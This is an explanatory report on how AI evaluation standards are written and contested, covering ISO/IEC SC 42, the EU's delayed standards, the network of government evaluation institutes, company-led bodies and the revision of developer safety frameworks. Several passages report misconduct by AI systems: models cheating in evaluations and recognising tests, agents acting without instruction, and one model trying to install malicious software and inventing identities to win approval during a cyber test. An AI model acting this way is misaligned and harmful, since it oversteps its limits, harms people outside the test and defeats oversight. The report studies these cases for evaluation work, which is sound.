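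Public money can also change the outcome of votes. Roberts and Ziosi heard that countries in the Global South often abstain because they take little part in the work. Suppose 30 countries vote on a draft and 21 are in favour. It passes with 70%. If grants allowed five more countries to follow the work and all five voted against, support would drop to 60% and the draft would fail. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South, but found few examples of them. Singapore took a cheaper approach around its plenary, hosting training for Southeast Asian neighbours and a workshop for officials from 15 countries.

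Adding people to a committee can slow it down. Interviewees complained that people who attended only occasionally reopened questions the group had nearly settled. A funder that pays for one trip at a time could easily make this worse.

According to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies are largely absent from formal standards work because they have no tradition of it and their products work without it. This is an argument for making participation a condition of government funding, since developers' engineers know things about elicitation and test harnesses that few other people in SC 42 can know, though a developer may not send its best engineers.

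### Europe's delayed standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with them. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver by the end of April 2025 standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed the deadline.

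JTC 21 had hoped to reuse much of SC 42's work. Roberts and Ziosi report that CEN and CENELEC will adopt some international standards directly, but that others were inadequate for the Act. ISO's approach to risk is largely about threats to an organisation and its goals, while the Act is about threats to people's health, safety and rights. The committee therefore had to write much new text on subjects that engineers had rarely tried to standardise. It also started work before the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

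In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. They gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee, and allowed a standard to be published directly after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual second vote. Both changes save time but remove some of what makes a formal standard worth having, because fewer people write the text and national bodies lose their last chance to reject it.

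Later that year, the Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, giving the late standards as a reason. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* gives the new date for the main group of systems as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. A company that dislikes the rules therefore gains 16 months when the committee is slow. This gives companies a bad incentive to delay standards, though it isn't evidence that any company slowed JTC 21 down on purpose.

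The 2023 request was about high-risk systems, and general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, so none of this work would have given frontier developers a test for dangerous capabilities even if it had been on time.

### A government code as the first draft

The UK got a standard much faster by writing the text itself. In January 2025, its government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, after a public consultation in 2024. It had planned from the start to offer the code to ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, which companies and governments join directly. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and has since turned it into a full European standard.

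The UK had done this before with its 2018 code for internet-connected devices, such as baby monitors and smart speakers, which became an ETSI specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020.

The three-month figure understates the total time because it excludes the officials' drafting and consultation. They did that work before the committee took over, when one author was in charge and a two-thirds vote wasn't needed. ETSI's members could then amend a complete text, which is much quicker than arguing over what to write. The content also helped, because most security engineers would agree with the code's 13 principles, such as securing the supply chain and keeping a record of data and models. One principle is that organisations should test their systems, but the code doesn't define a common score that would make one developer look worse than another.

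A funding condition could copy this route. The government could pay a developer and an independent tester to write a complete draft together, consult on it, and then offer it to ETSI or SC 42, instead of telling the developer to attend meetings. The US agency NIST is piloting a similar process called "zero drafts", in which it writes an early text, gathers comments from people who would never join a committee, and passes the result on. Some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that commenting on a draft is no substitute for taking part directly. That is a fair objection, though a good comment on an early draft may change more than joining a working group and staying silent.

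### Thirty-six months and seven weeks

Epoch AI has found that the leading AI model changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change about 22 times during a 36-month project, and three times just in the 21 weeks between the opening of the final vote on Part 2 and the publication of Part 2.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a standard doesn't have to change with every new model. A rule that testers must report how many prompts they used applies equally well to all 22 models. How long a standard stays useful depends on how long its test method works, and some methods still don't last long. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and by June it could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. A formal standard that prescribed those tasks would have been out of date five months into a three-year project.

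Even standards that only define terms can fall behind the technology. SC 42 published its standard on AI terms in 2022, just before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. In 2025, the amendment to add terms for generative AI was still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025). That year's committee business plan includes a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is AI that matches people across most tasks) on one working group's list for five or more years ahead.

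ISO and IEC have tried to speed up the process. The new Directives allow the vote on a proposal to be shortened from 12 weeks to 8, and cancel preliminary ideas that make no progress for 24 months. They also replace the old fast tracks with a single adoption process, through which certain outside organisations can submit a text they have written. Roberts and Ziosi worried about the old fast tracks because less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own text adopted. The new process will probably raise the same worry.

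### What formal bodies can standardise

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should concentrate on the "trailing edge", meaning problems that people already understand fairly well, rather than the "leading edge". In practice, formal bodies would write standards for processes and management, which change slowly and which an auditor can certify. Industry consortia and government evaluation institutes would write the detailed specifications, such as which tasks to set and how to score them, and the formal standard would refer to their work.

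Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. The first is to let newer organisations replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when TCP/IP beat ISO's protocols. They reject this because companies needed internet standards for compatibility, but need some outside pressure to adopt safety standards, and governments already rely on formal bodies when applying such pressure. The second is for the formal bodies to use their faster procedures more often. Roberts and Ziosi think this would weaken the consensus that gives formal standards their authority and would still be slower than a consortium.

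The paper's evidence comes from fairness, which is probably the hardest topic to reach consensus on, so its argument about conflicting values applies only weakly to tests of hacking or biological knowledge. Its argument about speed applies better, since methods for testing capabilities change at least as fast as methods for testing bias. The paper also describes formal bodies' links with the government institutes as weak, but Singapore's proposal cites the institutes' joint tests and open-source testing tools, so those links may be getting stronger.

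SC 42 has already begun to divide the work in roughly this way. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that makes AI benchmarks, reports that Parts 2 and 3 of the testing series cite its benchmarks as examples, and it is now helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8. These examples are not binding. If SC 42 required a particular benchmark, it would have to cite either a fixed version or whatever version is current. Developers might train on a fixed version long before the next revision, while citing the current version would let the consortium change an international standard without asking the countries that voted for it.

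## Government evaluation institutes and their shared methods

SC 42 can adopt methods from public testers as well as from consortia. A government that wants a standard for testing AI can hire its own testers, publish their methods, and let standards bodies adopt whatever works, instead of paying a company to draft one. This avoids a common problem with funding conditions, because a ministry can supervise its own staff far more easily than a company that already has its grant. But the testers still need access to models, and a handful of American companies own most of the important ones.

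### The network and its joint tests

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Shortly before its first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged the members to seek consensus on safety practices, particularly on the frameworks in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous abilities. The members began with the narrower question of how to run a test. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

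The first joint test used Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes called the test a proof of concept, meant to explore questions of method rather than produce new safety findings. Because the model was open, no institute needed a company's permission, and all could start from the same weights, the numbers that make up the model.

Two copies of a model with the same weights can score differently on the same evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) lists several reasons. For example, whoever hosts the model may store the weights less precisely to save money, or make a mistake in the template that formats each prompt. Either can make the model perform worse, and the average score alone may not reveal why. The network therefore advises evaluators to try a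 few questions first and compare the results with the developer's published scores.

Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, which tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and human reviewers didn't always agree with the automated grader.

A model can look safer in one language than in another only because the grader is worse at spotting harmful answers in that language. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 prompts in English and 100 of 1,000 in Telugu. If the grader catches 90 of the English ones and 60 of the Telugu ones, and raises no false alarms, the testers will report harmful answers to 9% of prompts in English and 6% in Telugu.

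A third exercise, which AISI published in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

### From a list of principles to a document

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that the members had agreed on by February 2026. Most are uncontroversial, such as that an evaluation should have a clear objective and that a policymaker should be able to understand the main findings. The post also lists five open questions. For example, participants thought report templates could be useful but couldn't agree on how flexible to make them. This is slightly discouraging, since a reporting format should be among the easiest things to standardise.

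The network completed its first best-practice document in July, when members met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the document as guidance for third-party evaluators, who work outside the company that made the model. The document covers automated tests, in which a program or another model grades the answers, and is limited to existing tests, such as public benchmarks.

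The most useful rule in the network's document is to keep the data for tuning a test separate from the data for the final score. Elicitation involves trying many prompts and settings, and some will do well by luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly with any prompt. A tester who tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the best result will get about 90% on average, with the extra ten points due entirely to selecting the highest score.

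To prevent this, evaluators should divide the questions into three groups that don't overlap. They use two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves, 70 to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. They shouldn't look at the last group until they finish tuning. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set of questions can tune on a smaller share.

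The document also helps with the dispute between ARC Prize and OpenAI over harnesses. The network separates how a model produces its answers from how testers judge them. Testers should always judge answers by the same criteria, but whether to standardise prompts and settings as well depends on what they want to learn. By that reasoning, both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores were legitimate, provided readers knew which harness produced each.

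Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the model version, the company hosting the model, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on. They should report results with a margin of error. None of this is mandatory, and on several harder matters the network gives advice but leaves the main question open:

| Matter | What evaluators should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Isolate the test, cut off the internet where possible, scan transcripts | How to score a run in which the model cheated |
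| A model that recognises a test | Report any remarks that show it | How to measure awareness that the model doesn't express |
| Grading by another model | Compare a sample with human judgements | How much disagreement is acceptable |
| Cost | Balance the number of questions and attempts against the budget | Whether a cheaper version of a test is good practice |

The first row would not have helped METR choose among its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has faced a similar problem. Two days before announcing the network's document, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its own evaluations of cyber abilities.

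Cost also affects evaluation results. AISI had found earlier that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes the agent's measured ability and how fast frontier AI appears to improve. If a small charity runs a test on a small computing budget and a government runs it on a large one, the same model will look safer in the charity's results.

The network also left out of the document the interpretation of results, tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. These include most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk, so the first shared method covers the easier part of the field. That was a reasonable place to start because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and AISI says the network will give particular attention to agents next.

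Members have written papers on three of the five open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of just the models inside them. France's wrote about what to prioritise on a small budget, and recommended starting from the decision the test is meant to inform. Canada's argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can but hold back details such as datasets on chemical weapons. A standards body could make the same distinction when it publishes a test method.

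### The American centre

Much of the network's document builds on an American draft. The US evaluation institute is part of NIST. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a recent executive order that requires agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Most of the work below dates from when the centre was still called CAISI.

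In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements also allow tests in classified settings. METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill for that kind of access, and few other outsiders get it.

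The network's document is based on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST released the draft in late January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (Smith, 2026) describes its three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft includes advice on whether to give the model internet access, since a model that can search the web may find the answers there. According to the draft, automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and work less well for subjective tasks or those that involve people.

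The network adopted the draft's three principles for designing a test: comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs. The document it published in July still cited the initial public draft. One member's unfinished text thus became the starting point for guidance from all ten.

A common data format would help evaluators combine their results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has developed one. The claim that CAISI has adopted this format remains unconfirmed, since the published accounts of CAISI's agreements and drafts don't mention it.

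### Two kinds of accuracy

In February 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-3, a document about statistics. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that the document distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

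For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about laboratory work, and a model always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. The score is 80% every time the tester repeats the benchmark, so there is no uncertainty about the model's accuracy on it.

Now suppose that the authors of the benchmark drew those 100 questions at random from many thousands that they could have asked. A different draw might have been a bit easier or harder. The best estimate of generalised accuracy is still 80%, but it has a standard error of

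√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%. Repeating the same 100 questions doesn't narrow it. The tester needs new questions, and quadrupling them to 400 halves the standard error to 2 points.

The difference could easily change a decision. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 85% or more, this model would score below that threshold on the benchmark, but its accuracy on the wider population of questions could plausibly be above it. The wider population is usually what matters for judging risk, because a criminal won't stick to the benchmark's 100 questions.

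The network's rule on tuning makes scores less precise. By the same formula, a tester with 200 questions who keeps 50 for the final score gets a standard error of nearly 6 points, and the interval widens to between 69% and 91%. The rule is usually still worth following because it removes a bias, but it makes small benchmarks much less informative.

NIST also recommends a family of statistical tools, generalised linear mixed models, that can estimate uncertainty more precisely. In the simplest version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

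log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population and uses the data to find which questions are unusually hard and how able each model is.

These tools work only if the analyst describes the data correctly. If a benchmark has 100 questions about just ten experiments, a single error about one experiment may cause a model to get ten questions wrong. An analyst who treats the questions as independent will be too confident in the result. A standard could require evaluators to state such assumptions, which would take almost no effort and let readers check them.

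### From public methods to formal standards

In May 2026 NIST reorganised its AI consortium, which has more than 280 member organisations, and assigned one of its six task groups to write "zero drafts" on testing for standards bodies to take up. Another group is writing templates for documenting models and tests.

The consortium's record so far is hard to judge, so a company has little evidence for deciding whether joining is worth an engineer's time. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST hadn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since the consortium began in 2024.

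In the UK, AISI wants to develop best practice with companies, which would likewise supply material to the standards bodies instead of competing with them. Its October 2026 post lists the practices it considers most urgent for frontier developers. The UK and Canada also renewed their partnership on AI security that month. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), they plan to work together on security standards compatible across borders and will explore coordinated evaluations.

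AISI may have had more influence through software than through documents. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a free program that sends questions to a model, runs the model's tools and records the results. The network recommends Inspect and a similar program from Singapore, Moonshot, to avoid mistakes in custom code. In June 2026, AISI added a playbook with much of the rest of its testing code, which it says other organisations can use to build "their own AISI". Evaluators who adopt these tools get common log formats and default settings without a vote. TCP/IP spread similarly, through use, while committees were still working on its rival. But Inspect standardises less than TCP/IP did, because two teams can run the same test in it with different prompts and budgets and get different scores.

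The institutes' own texts have started to converge, although there are many separate initiatives. The network's document draws on the American draft, a British elicitation protocol and Singapore's starter kit. Singapore has also taken its approach to SC 42 in the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8. Some observers see duplication across the wider field. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes "a cacophony rather than solutions", and lists a Japanese-led G7 project, the EU's AI Act, American evaluations and principles from a United Nations panel.

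### Speed, secrets and staff

Public institutes can publish guidance much faster than SC 42. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, and about five months later it released ten voluntary practices jointly with two security agencies. The practices cover AI agents that act without instruction during training or testing, and include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. ISO/IEC 42119-8, by contrast, had not reached the committee stage a year after countries voted on it. NIST had the advantage of not having to persuade dozens of countries, but the network's ten members also took only about five months to get from their list of principles to a finished document.

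The institutes had their own reasons to hurry. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software and invented identities to get people to approve its actions, and that researchers stopped the test after about an hour. In an October update on its security, AISI admitted that work remained. A developer asked to copy a government's test set-up would want that work finished first.

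Government testers are also well placed to keep test questions secret, since they have no model to sell. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps secret.

CEPA notes that the US has had a classified benchmarking process since June. Classified tests may be the only sensible way to find out whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon, but they cannot become an international standard, and other countries have to take the results on trust.

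Hiring is harder for a government than for a developer. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules and a slow clearance process that can exclude experts from classified discussions if they haven't lived in the UK for long. The UK government gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, which was generous for a public research body. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers.

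### Access that depends on others

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements and does not approve or ban them. Its access to models began to look fragile in the autumn of 2026. AISI said in a September letter that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to Mythos 5.1. Reports that month also said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* traces the story to Politico, which relied on two anonymous sources, one of them a senior American official.

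On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats this as the end of an American block, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

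Losing access to the newest models for even a few months would hurt AISI's work on standards. Testing methods go out of date as models improve, and testers usually discover this when a method fails on a new model. An institute without the newest models could still write good advice on logs and margins of error, but its advice on elicitation or cheating would be based on the previous generation of models.

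Having AI developers in the same country doesn't protect an institute from politics either. The American centre has had three names in three years. When CAISI signed its agreements in May, NIST said they built on earlier partnerships that had been renegotiated to match the priorities of the commerce secretary and the White House. The technical work seems to have survived these changes fairly well, and NIST restarted a consortium group on chemical and biological security. A company deciding whether to build its testing around NIST's methods might still wonder what the next administration will want.

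### China's absence

China isn't a member of the network. The institutes can still test Chinese models that developers release for download. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. But they can't test unreleased Chinese models this way, and Chinese evaluators have no part in deciding how the tests work.

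Some of those evaluators want something similar to what the network is building. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and the British standards body BSI. Their first recommendation for joint action is to coordinate safety evaluations so that they produce comparable evidence. They also assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions.

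The writing group was mostly Chinese, and the report doesn't represent any government's position, so it is only modest evidence that the Chinese government would accept shared tests. It is also not obvious that the network should invite China now. Ten friendly governments can agree on a document in months partly because they already share information, and some of the most useful tests involve secrets that the US would not show to a rival. Chinese experts can read what the network publishes, but they can rewrite it only if someone submits it to a body such as SC 42, where China also has a vote.

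## How companies write and influence evaluation standards

Only countries vote in SC 42, but companies have other ways to shape an evaluation standard. They can put staff on national delegations, start a consortium, publish methods that other people copy, or pay the organisations that test their models. Much of this is useful, because developers know things about frontier models that outsiders can't easily learn. But developers also gain from standards that their models already meet, and they often employ the engineers who know most about the tests their models have to pass.

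### Seats on formal committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, the committee behind the EU's late AI standards, for its study *Bias Baked In* (2025). About 55% worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, and about 9% represented civil society, a ratio of roughly six to one. The gap in hours spent on committee work is probably wider, as Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees suggested.

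The headcount doesn't show that companies got what they wanted. It counts manufacturers that buy AI models together with companies that sell them, and the two may well disagree about who should have to prove that a model is safe. Consultants are hard to classify because their clients could be anyone. The European bodies also let consumer groups and trade unions comment on drafts but not vote. A committee without companies could easily write requirements that nobody can meet. Comparing each member's comments with the final text would give better evidence, but the comments aren't public.

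Frontier developers also belong to formal standards bodies. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it takes part in SC 42, NIST's AI consortium, and groups that work on internet protocols, login security and labels for AI-generated content. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, however, described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work. Both accounts could be right, because a company can belong to a committee but rarely send anyone to its meetings.

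### Choosing a forum

A company with a draft standard can often choose which standards body to take it to. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a sponsor wants people to adopt its technology, but users can't fully judge the technology's quality, so the sponsor asks a standards body to approve it. A body that is friendlier to the sponsor approves more easily but convinces fewer users. The sponsor therefore picks the friendliest body that users will still believe. It can also offer concessions, such as free use of its patents, to win over users who doubt the body.

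A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. Let a be what users already think of the proposal, b its hidden quality, and c the value to them of any concessions. They adopt the standard if they expect a + b + c to be at least zero. The standards body can see b, but it favours the sponsor by an amount B, so it approves whenever a + b + c + B is at least zero. If b is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 10, users will act on the body's approval only if

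B ≤ 10 + a + c

Suppose users are sceptical, with a = −4, and the sponsor concedes nothing. A perfectly strict body (B = 0) would approve the proposal 30% of the time. A body with B = 6 would approve it 60% of the time, and users would only just believe its approval, so the sponsor chooses that body. A concession worth 2 to users would let the sponsor use a body with B = 8, which would approve the proposal 80% of the time. Whether the concession is worthwhile depends on how much the sponsor loses by making it. A sponsor that users trusted more, with a = −2, could use the B = 8 body without conceding anything.

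Chiao, Lerner and Tirole later compared the rules of real standards organisations and found, as they expected, that those friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them.

The model fits AI evaluation imperfectly. It assumes that users can reject a standard they don't believe in, which keeps the sponsor from choosing too friendly a standards body. Business customers of AI companies can do this, but third parties harmed by an AI system cannot. Sponsors can therefore choose a weaker body if customers care mostly about things other than harm to third parties.

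### Appia

The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit best known for hosting open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to write specifications for assessing AI systems. Appia has 13 founding members. Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply models, computing platforms or chips. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens mostly use AI in their own products and services. Nemko and Naaia work on testing and compliance, and Armilla AI insures AI systems.

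Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list. OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing for AI, announced in July that it had joined (OPAQUE, 2026), but there is no public report that Anthropic or Meta has joined.

Appia's specifications have a "Requirements and Guidance" layer, which covers what a company has to do, and an "Assessment Enablement" layer, which covers how an assessor can check it. For example, a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 might require a company to control a risk, and an Appia specification would add criteria for deciding whether it has. According to the Appia Foundation, members write the specifications in working groups that any member can join. At launch, Appia had not yet set up its advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. Anyone can use the finished specifications for free, although some refer to ISO documents that cost money.

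Appia's plan relies heavily on "evidence pass-through". Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* uses a recruitment tool to explain the problem. One company makes the language model, another adapts it to judge candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's software, and the employer chooses the settings. Under the plan, each would document its own part, and the others could rely on that evidence without repeating the tests.

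This could save a lot of work, but it makes the criteria for model developers unusually important. If 1,000 products use the same model and the criteria for testing it are too weak, all 1,000 inherit the problem. Clubic complains that the companies the EU's AI Act is meant to regulate are writing the technical criteria for complying with it. Appia did start a workstream on the Act immediately, but it says that meeting its specifications is a technical result and doesn't make anyone legally compliant, so a regulator can still reject the specifications.

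Appia fits the forum-shopping model fairly well. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* points out that a large company working alone would probably have written a framework that suited itself, and that a neutral host lets rivals work together without one of them controlling the result. The host makes the specifications more credible, and joining commits a developer to little, because members don't promise that their models will pass any assessment.

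The other members may be a better safeguard than the host. Siemens and Mastercard need reliable evidence about the models they buy, and Armilla loses money if lenient criteria lead it to insure a bad system. But none of the founders represents people outside the supply chain, so Appia could easily neglect harms that customers have little commercial reason to ask about.

### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

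The Frontier Model Forum deals with those risks directly, but its members are the companies that create them. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside assessors. A developer first checks whether a model has a dangerous capability, then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can help with either step "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to involve them.

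The Forum is therefore close to the friendly end of the model, and it mostly publishes advice. This is useful because engineers from four rival developers can compare how they test for biological risk without first persuading dozens of countries. Outsiders would also struggle to write the Forum's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, because companies see many more real attacks than anyone else. But if a government made the Forum's advice mandatory without changing it, companies would be writing the rules they have to follow.

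MLCommons has more varied members, including chip makers, cloud companies and universities. It began with speed tests for AI hardware, where companies had an obvious interest both in having a common test and in shaping it to favor their own products. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many of its prompts are secret. Models are graded from poor to excellent, and a "good" grade means roughly that the model does as well as a reference built from freely available models.

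A relative grade is practical because nobody knows what the right absolute score is. But it bases the middle of the scale on what the industry already achieves, so if all models are unsafe in some respect, an average one still gets "good". The top grade partly solves this by using a fixed limit on the share of harmful answers, but a company can advertise a "good" grade without mentioning how far it is from the top.

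### A standards authority of the companies' own

In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and write the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation. The companies hadn't settled whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's evaluation centre. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round.

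*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes how the companies first wanted federal oversight and then planned their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). At first this looks like forum shopping. SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, but FINRA has two advantages that SAFA would lack: a government agency supervises it, and the law requires most brokers to join.

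It counts in the companies' favor that they first asked for the stricter forum. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called in July for a standards body with US government backing. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. A company that wanted the weakest credible forum would be unlikely to start by asking for a regulator, unless it expected to be refused or hoped that a regulator would burden its rivals more.

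Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, suspects that the leading AI companies would use safety rules to keep competitors out. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Ferguson replied that such requests could look like "moat digging". Open-model developers have the same worry about SAFA. The power to decide which models count as frontier would matter most, because a broad definition could require small developers to run tests that only large ones can afford.

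A set of company pledges followed in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies and six governments signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies accept some independent testing and promise to follow common technical standards. How anyone will enforce this is unclear. The main developers have not all chosen the same forums:

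| Developer | Founded the Frontier Model Forum | Founded Appia | Plans SAFA | Signed the Paris call in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No (joined later) | No | No | No |

OpenAI's row shows that it joined every forum, which doesn't look much like shopping for one lenient forum. A seat in each gives the company some influence over whichever one governments end up using. Meta's row shows that a developer can also stay out. Lerner and Tirole's sponsor never wants to do that because it needs approval to get adopted, whereas Meta can release a model without anyone's approval.

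### Safety frameworks as standards

The most influential company documents so far are the developers' safety frameworks. Each developer sponsors, writes and approves its own.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards, mainly ISO 31000, which covers risk in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. It found that the company frameworks and the international standards each included things the other lacked.

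The companies' frameworks were more specific than the general risk standards. They identify particular dangers and the test results that call for more safeguards. Some include channels for reporting serious incidents, and several provide for outside testing, which rarely appears in the general standards. An ISO standard written before general-purpose models could hardly have included these details.

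The ISO standards were better at making an organisation explain itself. They define risk as a combination of how bad an event would be and how likely it is, while most frameworks use capability thresholds and don't state how these relate to risk. Suppose two developers promise extra safeguards once a model can "significantly help" someone make a biological weapon. One might mean that the chance of an attack doubles from a very low level, and the other that it reaches 1% a year. The second company would tolerate far more risk under the same wording, and ISO's approach would make both explain what they meant. The ISO standards also require top management to provide enough staff and money for the work, while most frameworks are vague about this.

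Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, which seems right. But a committee that borrows from a developer's framework needs to know which version it is using, because the frameworks keep changing. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how well developers tell readers about those changes. He collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with each company's changelogs and announcements, and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about the change.

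Eight of the pairs came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts didn't mention 118 of them at all. For another 134, they named the general kind of commitment but not what had changed or in which direction, as when a changelog says only that procedural commitments changed. Under Zhu's strict measure, which counts both groups, the "silent revision rate" is

(118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

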